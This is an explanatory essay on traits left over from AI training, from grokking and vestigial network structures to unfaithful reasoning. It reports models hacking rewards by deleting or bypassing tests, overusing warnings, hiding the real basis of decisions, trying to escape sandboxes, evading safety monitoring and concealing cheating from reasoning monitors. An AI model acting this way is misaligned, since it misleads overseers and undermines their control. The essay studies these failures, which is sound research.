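Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, caught similar problems earlier. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes what the company found in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. A reward meant to encourage honesty favoured answers with warnings and qualifications, so the model overused them. It also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. Anthropic restored a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training tasks before continuing. Restoring a saved copy removes a new trait completely if the developer notices it in time, an option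 that breeders like Belyaev did not have.

The extra warnings are an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing what the developer wanted. It is often more blatant in programming tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model can pass by making its program quit before the tests run, or by writing the answers the tests expect directly into the program.

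A model that learns such tricks may also start to misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts the best-known example, a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. That experiment did not involve reward hacking, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* cites 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues as showing that reward hacking can also cause emergent misalignment.

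In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and nicknamed it "Hacker Opus". It cheated and hacked on many graded tasks. On tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

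ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same model. Anthropic reviewed its real training tasks that spring and found loopholes, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10 per cent of them. It then trained the model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack internal and outside systems, change its own reward and avoid safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave this way to a similar degree. Neither did the same model before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

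MacDiarmid and colleagues found a broad effect and Qi and colleagues found a narrow one, but both effects may be real. The experiments could differ in the models, the training tasks or the tests of misbehaviour, any of which might affect how far a habit spreads. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model's interpretation of its behaviour might also matter. In Evans's experiment, a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming worse in general. Similarly, a model that exploits a loophole to get through training may have no reason to behave badly elsewhere.

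*Shallow Beliefs* makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It reports an attempt to teach a model a harmless interpretation of reward hacking in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented the practice as compatible with good behaviour. One was a made-up article about how AI safety researchers had come to value the search for loopholes. The training did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. An explanation in the request itself may work better than a general belief learned from documents.

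The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist has another theory, also described by Astral Codex Ten, that distinguishes reflexes, which a model can produce without first reasoning in writing, from plans that take many steps. According to this theory, a reflex, such as starting an answer like a clickbait headline, spreads from training to ordinary use, but elaborate cheating appears only where it helps to achieve a goal. Goblins fit the theory well, since they spread to every kind of conversation, and Hacker Opus fits too. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is harder to fit. Nostalgebraist's own evidence is that two models with a record of cheating on benchmarks never tried anything similar in everyday use.

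OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a different distinction, between training tasks with automatic graders and those with graders that apply looser written criteria. A model can hack the automatic graders but can only flatter or mislead the others. In Astral Codex Ten's interpretation of Schulman, models treat human users more like the looser graders, so they misbehave towards people in subtler ways.

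Even if cheating stays within graded tasks, a model can mistake a real situation for a graded one. ITmedia recounts three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In its early analysis, Anthropic pointed partly to the models' tendency to explain away evidence that contradicted their assumptions. The company does not blame reward hacking alone for such incidents.

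Good behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that OpenAI trained partly on realistic conversations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. These conversations were a small part of its reinforcement learning, but the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. The trained traits were also harder to erode through later harmful training. OpenAI rewarded these traits on purpose, so they were not hitchhikers, but their spread from one subject to another resembles the goblins' spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones.

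## Leftover structures inside trained networks

People noticed the goblins because they appeared in ChatGPT's answers. A leftover structure inside a network is harder to find, since it may not affect the answers.

Suppose some neurons once helped a model predict the next word, but nothing later in the network uses their output any more. Changing their weights makes no difference to the loss, so gradient descent doesn't alter them. It has no counterpart to the mutations that gradually damage a cavefish's useless eyes.

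### How fast weight decay removes a structure

In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every weight, used or not, at each step by

1 − (step size × decay strength)

With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, an unused weight loses 0.00003 of its size per step. After *n* steps, the share left is 0.99997ⁿ:

| Steps | Share left with decay | Share left without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 100% |
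| 10,000 | 74% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 100% |

Developers usually reduce the step size as training goes on. This slows the decay, so more of the structure survives than the table suggests.

The calculation also assumes that the weights serve only the old structure, but one set of weights often serves several functions. A useful structure can preserve an old one that shares its weights, as with male nipples, or training can overwrite the old structure while improving the useful one. Many networks also rescale their internal signals, so a structure's output can stay strong after its weights have shrunk.

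### A network that lost its memorised answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) watched weight decay remove a structure from a small network. They trained it to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it began to get nearly all the other sums right too, a delayed success that researchers call "grokking".

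The finished network turned each number into angles on a circle and added the angles. It did this at five frequencies, meaning five different speeds of going round the circle. Nanda and colleagues could therefore remove those frequencies from the network's output at any stage and see how much its answers to the training sums depended on them. They found three phases:

| Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|
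| 0–1,400 | The network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. |
| 1,400–9,400 | The circular method formed, but the network still failed on new sums. |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution faded, and the network began to succeed on new sums. |

With their settings, an unused weight lost 0.1 per cent of its size per step, with one step per epoch. Over the 4,600 epochs of the last phase, such a weight would shrink to about 1 per cent of its original size. At the slower rate in the earlier table, it would keep 87 per cent. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never grokked.

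Even the finished network had some remnants. Removing everything except the five frequencies from its output cut its already tiny loss by 70 per cent.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay favours a general method over memorisation because, with enough training data, the general method can produce the right answers with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside models, reports that this theory correctly predicted further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

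Weight decay can also shrink neurons that could have been useful. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a similar task and studied a layer of 256 neurons. Nearly all took part when the network first fitted the training sums, but by the end about 84 were almost unused. A neuron faded if its gradient was small compared with the decay. The researchers used a form of decay that shrinks weights with small gradients especially fast.

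When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, none faded to the point of being almost unused. The network still used the same circular method, but its accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. Networks with faded neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast as networks without them, largely by using those neurons.

### Saphra's argument for studying a network's history

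Most researchers who study the insides of networks look only at the finished network. *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient by the language-model researcher Naomi Saphra, argues that this makes it hard to tell a useful explanation from a pleasing story. For example, a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick makes more sense once we know that cuckoos evolved to exploit other birds. Europeans once thought the small bird was being a generous host.

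Saphra suggests several ways in which someone who sees only the trained network could misread a structure in it. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything. Another structure may have needed it in order to develop, as sensitivity to light had to come before a complex eye. Or it may have competed with another structure and held it back. Her concern resembles Gould and Lewontin's objection to plausible stories about adaptation.

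In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra says an experiment on a finished model can also mislead. A researcher might switch off a neuron, see the model's French get worse, and conclude that the neuron is for French. But the neuron may just interact with many other parts, so switching it off disrupts them.

Saphra accepts that claims about causes require interventions, so she does not think studying a model's training history can replace experiments. She also accepts that researchers can establish some simple facts from a finished model, such as which neurons respond to which words. She asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers often save during training.

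### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

Her example in the interview is the class-selective neuron, which responds much more strongly to one kind of image, such as cats, than to others. Such neurons look important because a network seems to need a cat detector to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by discouraging selectivity during training. They scored each neuron by

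(average response to its favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average response of 3 to cats and 1 to everything else would score 0.5. The researchers added a penalty for high scores to the loss and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength.

In ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the best penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy near its original level. In ResNet20, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 20 while losing only about 2 per cent in accuracy, but cutting it never improved accuracy. Saphra's remark that networks improve without these neurons is therefore true of some networks but not all.

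These results show that networks can do without much of their selectivity, but not that it is vestigial, because a vestige must once have had a function. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an earlier function in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs and measured selectivity throughout. It rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next few in all but the last part of the network.

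The researchers then applied a penalty 20 times as strong as Leavitt and Morcos's best one to all but the last part of the network, where selectivity remains useful. The network ended up significantly less accurate if the penalty began with the first epoch, but accuracy hardly changed if it began after one epoch or more. Disabling the most selective neurons also did more damage early in training than later.

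This nearly fits Griffiths's definition of a vestige, since the neurons had an early use and mostly lost it. What that use was is less clear. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers briefly provide crude shortcuts for the later ones, but they have not established this. A strong penalty might also harm an untrained network in other ways. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network took 20 or more epochs to recover, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary for it.

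### Attention to grammar

Other structures turn out to matter. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. In BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, some heads specialise in grammar. One might link a verb to its object, and another might link a noun to its adjective.

BERT may not have needed its grammatical attention heads. Removing them from a trained model did more damage than removing other heads, but they might have been vestiges that had become entangled with working parts. Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that, across 25 separately trained models, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar.

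*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) therefore followed the heads through training. Grammatical attention appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The researchers then trained models with an extra term in the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. These are the averages for three models of each kind after 100,000 steps:

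| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the grammar test, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 0.50. Models that could not develop grammatical attention still scored 0.67, so they had learned other ways to handle some grammar. But they were clearly worse, so the heads were not just a side effect. One weakness of the experiment is that the penalty discouraged *any* head from linking these words, so it may have deprived the model of useful information as well as specialised heads.

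The last row suggests that grammatical attention competes with some other useful strategy early in training. Suppressing it briefly gave the other strategy time to develop. The benefit was small and was no longer significant after longer training.

### Heads that change jobs

Researchers have since found that part of a network can change its function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. If the prompt gives ten countries with their capitals and then an eleventh country, a good model will supply the eleventh capital.

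*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had attributed much of this ability to induction heads. An induction head finds where the current word last appeared and helps the model repeat what came next. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the head makes "cat" more likely. Other researchers had found function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to a model's internal activity can make it do the task without any examples.

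Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, which had confounded earlier experiments. To separate the effects, the researchers disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads did much more.

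In the seven models whose training the researchers followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually changed, but no function-vector head became an induction head. The old job may have been a stepping stone to the new one, as with an exaptation. Or these heads may still do both jobs, and only seem to have changed because the measure of induction picks up less of what they do. Yin and Steinhardt find this less likely, because heads with little sign of induction also matter a great deal. As a direct test, they suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

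The remaining induction heads help models use earlier text, so they are not vestiges either. Models usually predict the 500th word or word piece of a text better than the 50th because they have more text to go on, and disabling these heads reduces that advantage. Anyone who tested only the models' ability to learn from examples would have wrongly concluded that the heads were useless.

### Features across checkpoints

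*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked many thousands of features through 32 checkpoints of two models. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as a plural noun. The study used a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared by several checkpoints and estimates how strong each feature is at each checkpoint.

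Some features existed before training began, because random starting weights happen to respond to particular words. These features faded gradually. They are leftovers but not vestiges, because training had never selected them for anything. Most other features began to form at around step 1,000. Once formed, they usually lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

That figure can be misleading, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps. A feature that formed after step 10,000 and lasted to the end would appear in at most 12 checkpoints, or 38 per cent. A feature can also persist without doing anything useful.

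Ge and colleagues did find features whose importance changed. In a sentence that begins "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match "are" to "teachers", not "desk". Three features that mark the parts of such phrases were each the most important for this task at different times. One of them recognises the ends of phrases like "near the desk" more accurately than another with a similar function.

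### Testing whether a structure is used

To distinguish a vestige from a working part or a by-product, researchers need to know what it did earlier as well as what it does now. In the simplest cases, disabling it would have these effects:

| | Early in training | In the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Part that still works | Harm, if it has formed | Harm |
| Vestige | Harm | Little or none |
| By-product that never did anything | Little or none | Little or none |

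Ablation is the quickest test, but it can miss a working part if another part takes over its job. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone. Removing one doesn't reduce accuracy, so each looks useless when tested separately, but removing both might cut accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that models use to represent whether something is animate, then searched the remaining connections for a backup. It found no compact backup that worked well, though another search method might have found one.

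Overlap between parts can also make ablation exaggerate each part's contribution. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model of gene activity in cells. The effect of removing two related features together was only 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. For three features, it was 59 per cent.

Ablation can make a vestige look useful. Suppose an old head still produces a signal that no longer helps, and another part of the network has learned to cancel it. Removing the head leaves the other part cancelling a signal that isn't there, which can spoil the output. Switching a head off completely may also give the rest of the network an input it has never handled. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this risk by replacing each head's output with its average.

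Training a network without the structure avoids these problems, because the other parts develop without it. This test shows whether a network needs to learn the structure, but not whether a network that has learned it still uses it. A structure might be essential in the first epoch and unused afterwards, and only penalties that start at different times, like Ranadive and colleagues', would reveal this. The test also takes a lot of compute, since each trial requires training another model.

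Checkpoints take less work to use if somebody has saved them. A structure that appears just before an ability may make that ability possible. But timing is weak evidence when many things happen at once, as they do around step 1,000 in Ge and colleagues' models. Saphra also points out that companies rarely give outsiders access to their models' checkpoints.

Training a model repeatedly from different random starts can show whether models with more of a structure are also better at some task, but it can miss a real connection if the models hardly differ. This may be why the comparison of 25 models found no link between grammatical attention and performance on grammar, although Chen and colleagues found one using their penalty.

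Repeated runs can also show whether a structure is an accident of one run. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny language model four times and found much the same internal organisation each time, including a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. Such regularity makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that a structure is useful, since every giraffe has the same useless detour in its laryngeal nerve.

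### What later training leaves in place

A model's earlier tendencies can also survive later training. After pretraining, developers use far less data to train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage often called alignment training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models therefore tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound, which makes a more thoroughly aligned model revert faster when it is trained back towards its earlier behaviour.

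Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. Good predictions save space, because a word the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, while a word it gives 1/8 takes three. A model of limited size compresses a mixture of datasets best if it gives priority to the largest. They prove that, under certain assumptions, adding a small amount of new data worsens the model's compression of each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, performance on the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

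The theorem assumes the model compresses all the data together. Real models learn from one dataset after another, which could give the most recent data an advantage the theorem leaves out. The case for elasticity therefore depends mainly on experiments.

Ji and colleagues report that the performance of aligned models fell quickly under further training, then much more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two more of their results. Training a model back towards its earlier behaviour produced a lower loss than training it forward. Models that had trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when later trained on bad ones. Part of that difference may be simply that a better-behaved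 model can decline more.

This persistence is unsurprising. Over 1,000 steps of later training, weight decay at the rate in the first table would remove only 3 per cent of an unused weight. Much of what a model learned in pretraining also stays in use, because a polite answer requires the same grammar and facts as a rude one. An old tendency that shares weights with this knowledge may therefore survive even strong weight decay.

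How long a behaviour lasts probably depends on more than the amount of data, since even a small amount of training by OpenAI in traits such as truthfulness made those traits harder to undo.

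## Leftover reasoning in models trained by reinforcement

Some of what a model writes before it answers may also be left over from training. Reinforcement learning often scores only the answer, so useless sentences in a chain of thought don't lower the model's score. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) proposes that training reinforces whatever reasoning text tended to accompany reward, whether or not it helped produce the right answer. This is trait hitchhiking applied to reasoning. Biddulph once expected training to remove every useless word, but came to see reinforcement learning as more like evolution, which leaves useless organs behind.

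### The loan officer

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion weights, to act as a loan officer. Each application asked for $5,000 and gave the applicant's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The instructions told the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay and write out its reasoning before recommending approval or rejection. But the reward followed a hidden rule, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

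The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and then followed it in 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. About 44 per cent of its responses mentioned nationality, hardly more than before training, and usually only while summarising the application.

Instead, the model wrote about money. The researchers gave it two loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's nationality. The applicant was a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When he was Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. When he was American, it said the same shortfall suggested financial strain and the same loan was a significant part of his income.

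Biddulph explains how training could produce this. At first the model has not learned the rule, but some of its recommendations are right by luck. Suppose it approves a Canadian after writing about her steady job. The update makes the model more likely to approve applicants like her and to mention steady jobs, although the job had nothing to do with the reward. Over many updates, the network learns to connect "Canadian" with approval directly, in the calculation that produces the answer. Reasoning that mentioned the rule would earn the same reward, but the model almost never writes such reasoning at first, so training has little of it to reinforce.

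Once nearly every answer is right, training has little further effect on the reasoning. Arditi and colleagues used GRPO, with eight answers to each application. If all eight are correct and correctly formatted, none scores above the average, so the reward no longer favours one style of reasoning over another. The model is likely to keep whatever mixture of stated and unstated reasoning it has by then.

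The researchers also tried rules based on other facts about the applicant. Training tended to make the model cite a fact more often if citing it had been associated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had been associated with wrong ones. One rule approved only people who spent more than they earned. After training on this rule, the model typically described a surplus as too small to support a loan and a deficit as too small to matter. Arditi and colleagues consider the overall pattern preliminary because they relied on another model to judge whether the reasoning really used a fact, which is often unclear.

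### Answering at once

If the loan model no longer needs its reasoning, it should do about as well without it. Arditi tested this for Biddulph by making the trained model give its recommendation immediately:

| | Answers that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

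About half the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The immediate answers kept 48 per cent of the trained model's advantage over guessing with the original instructions and 63 per cent with the new ones, so the network had clearly learned some direct connection between nationality and the answer.

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format, since the model had always written reasoning during training. Format does matter: changing the instructions alone raised accuracy by nearly eight points. But even with the better instructions, the error rate was 18.7 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and the test cannot show that the format caused all of those errors. Like ablation inside a network, the test removes whatever the reasoning contributed and also puts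 the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the reasoning had some influence on the model's answers. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality, kept the old reasoning and had the model answer again. If the answers had depended only on nationality, all of them would have flipped, but about 85 per cent stayed the same. The model's reasoning was favourable to Canadians and unfavourable to Americans, and its answers mostly followed the reasoning.

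One commenter objected that the model might still have settled on its answer before writing anything, and then used the text as a reminder. During training, the text and the nationality always indicated the same answer, so the model never had to learn which to rely on. Longer or more varied training might teach it to rely on nationality alone. Arditi agreed that the reasoning served as a reminder, and tried two further versions of the experiment. When the model could add to the old reasoning before answering, 75 per cent of its answers stayed the same, compared with about 37 per cent when it had only the first half and wrote the rest itself.

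"Vestigial" is therefore too strong a word for the loan model's reasoning, at least in the format it was trained on. A vestige in Griffiths's sense no longer contributes anything, but this text still seems to carry the decision to the answer. The financial argument is the part that looks useless, since the model adapts it to fit either decision.

Other models also fail to mention what influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The article also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, much as nationality did in the loan task.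 A model's failure to mention the real cause of its answer is thus poor evidence that its reasoning had no effect.

### Whether to penalise length

The main objection to Biddulph's hypothesis is that developers could easily remove useless reasoning by reducing the reward by a small amount, *λ*, for every token the model writes.

A commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that a model trained this way would keep little useless text if the reward otherwise depended only on the answer and the questions resembled those in training. The penalty would reduce useless text roughly as weight decay shrinks unused weights.

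The loan task suggests how small the penalty could be. A correct answer earned 2 points, and the reasoning took about 300 tokens. The reasoning raised accuracy from 81.3 to 99.5 per cent, which is worth 2 × 0.182 = 0.364 points, or about 0.0012 points per token. If *λ* were larger than that, the model would score better by answering at once. An even smaller penalty might be enough, because practice would probably make the model's immediate answers more accurate.

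Biddulph accepts that a length penalty would probably work but advises against it. A model under pressure to use fewer tokens might pack more meaning into each one, until people could no longer follow its reasoning. It might even hide information in ordinary-looking text (steganography). Biddulph also sees some value in useless reasoning. A length penalty would probably lead the loan model to write nothing before its answer, whereas the useless reasoning at least provides an unreliable record of how the model used to approach such applications. Biologists can similarly learn about the past from fossils, even where the fossils differ from living animals.

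*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, looked for the compressed reasoning that Biddulph feared. The researchers trained a seven-billion-weight model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for keeping close to a target number of tokens. In a short run, the target was 10 tokens for some problems and 500 for others. The model cut its responses to the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens and still got 86.5 per cent of them right, compared with 88.8 per cent of the 500-token problems.

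Stricter budgets made the model worse at mathematics but did not make its responses cryptic. After long training with a budget of 50 tokens, it mostly stopped calculating and concentrated on hitting that length exactly. In one problem, A runs a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, and the model had to find A's lead in metres. The correct answer is 56, but the model gave 14 and repeated it until it had written it three times, which brought its response to about the right length. In another run, the budgets shrank gradually, responses fell to about 180 tokens, and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

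These results are mildly reassuring about length penalties, although larger models might be better at compressing their reasoning. Rewarding longer reasoning may be riskier. A commenter on the SPAR project had trained a small model to forecast events, and its reasoning kept getting shorter. When the commenter rewarded it for writing about 1,000 tokens, it produced strange language, and with a higher target it produced complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the records, so this is only an anecdote, but a model with nothing useful to add would plausibly fill the space with whatever harmed its answer least.

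### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some models write gibberish even when training does not reward length. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to clear language for the final answer. The Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read. Illegible reasoning was more common on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger ones.

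If this gibberish were residue, removing it should not lower accuracy. Jose cut off the reasoning where it became hard to read and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This is evidence against the illegible passages being useless, but it does not show that the gibberish itself helped the model answer correctly. The cut also removed any readable steps after that point and forced the model to answer early, as in the loan test.

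Jose also had QwQ answer each question 100 times. On average, its answers were about equally likely to be right whether or not the reasoning was readable. So unreadable reasoning is probably not a superior private language, since a model should do better when using one.

The SPAR researchers deliberately induced gibberish by raising the sampling temperature during training, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. In several runs, a small model wrote more and more nonsense while its accuracy on school arithmetic held steady or improved. In one example, the model had to calculate how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. Scraps of computer code and text in half a dozen alphabets interrupted its reasoning, but the steps 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7 still appeared. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to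 ignore the nonsense.

Researchers also tried rewarding models for differing from their original versions. The models often solved the problem normally and then repeated punctuation marks hundreds of times, which earned the extra reward without affecting the answer. The reward directly favoured this gibberish, so it was not a leftover.

The SPAR researchers judged by reading the responses and did not test whether the gibberish affected the answers. Deleting it and asking the model to continue would give the model unfamiliar input, which also complicates Jose's result. They mention that a better test would be to train one copy of the original model on the full responses and another on the same responses without the gibberish, and see which does better.

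Their results and Jose's may both be right. A commenter suggested that a model might first pick up gibberish for no good reason and later start using it because it is there. The gibberish would then be an exaptation, and whether removing it did any harm would depend on how far training had gone.

### Measuring whether reasoning matters

Testing one task at a time cannot show how common useless reasoning is. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore developed two measures and applied them to 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and manipulating grids of numbers.

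Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after *k* tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives to its original answer. They do this for every *k* up to the full length, *T*, and compare each result with the probability after the complete reasoning:

causal importance = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

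JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.5 throughout the first half of its reasoning and 1 from then on. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.22 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the score is about 0.11. If the probability is already 1 before the model writes anything, the score is 0.

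A high score may partly reflect the model's difficulty with interrupted reasoning, as in the loan test. A score near zero is more convincing, because the model gives the same answer even when its reasoning is interrupted.

Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers first delete the answer from the reasoning. A second model then answers twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This standard is lenient because the reasoning can pass with steps missing.

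Neither measure tests whether the reasoning gives the model's real grounds. The loan model's reasoning concealed the rule, but the model might still do well on both measures, because its answer followed its reasoning and a reader could often guess the answer from the tone.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on each task and rewarded it only for its answers. Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for instance, the trained model wrote out the equations it needed. When it had to rotate or crop a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

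The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. This comparison is better evidence of useless reasoning than the loan test, because the model that answered directly had been trained to do so.

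However, useless reasoning is not necessarily vestigial. Reasoning whose causal importance fell during training had probably lost a use it once had, but reasoning whose importance was near zero throughout may never have helped with that task. The model may have written it only because it was instructed to.

Yu and colleagues could also make the reasoning matter more. They took eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero and showed the model some worked examples by a stronger model before reinforcement learning began. The examples contained reasoning but no separate final answer. These are the approximate scores at the end of training:

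| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, from about 30 per cent without examples to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. The model could benefit from reasoning on these tasks, but reinforcement learning alone had not led it to reason well. The outcome depended on the model's starting point, as it does for a population stuck on a local fitness peak.

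Adding either measure to the reward also raised both scores, without reducing accuracy. However, a model could earn the reward for causal importance by delaying an answer it could already give, or raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. Sufficiency still improved when the researchers deleted any restatement of the question from the reasoning.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

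Developers may be tempted to penalize reasoning that reveals bad behaviour, such as a plan to cheat. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly 30 per cent of the time, but can always pass by cheating. A pass earns 1 point, and mentioning the cheat in the reasoning subtracts 0.8. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, open cheating 0.2 and silent cheating 1. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but silent cheating still scores highest.

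Biddulph discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When rewarded only for the result, the model briefly wrote that it would delete the tests, and did so. When it also lost reward for mentioning such tricks, it wrote a long and apparently sincere attempt at the problem, added a vague phrase about adapting the test, and still deleted the tests.

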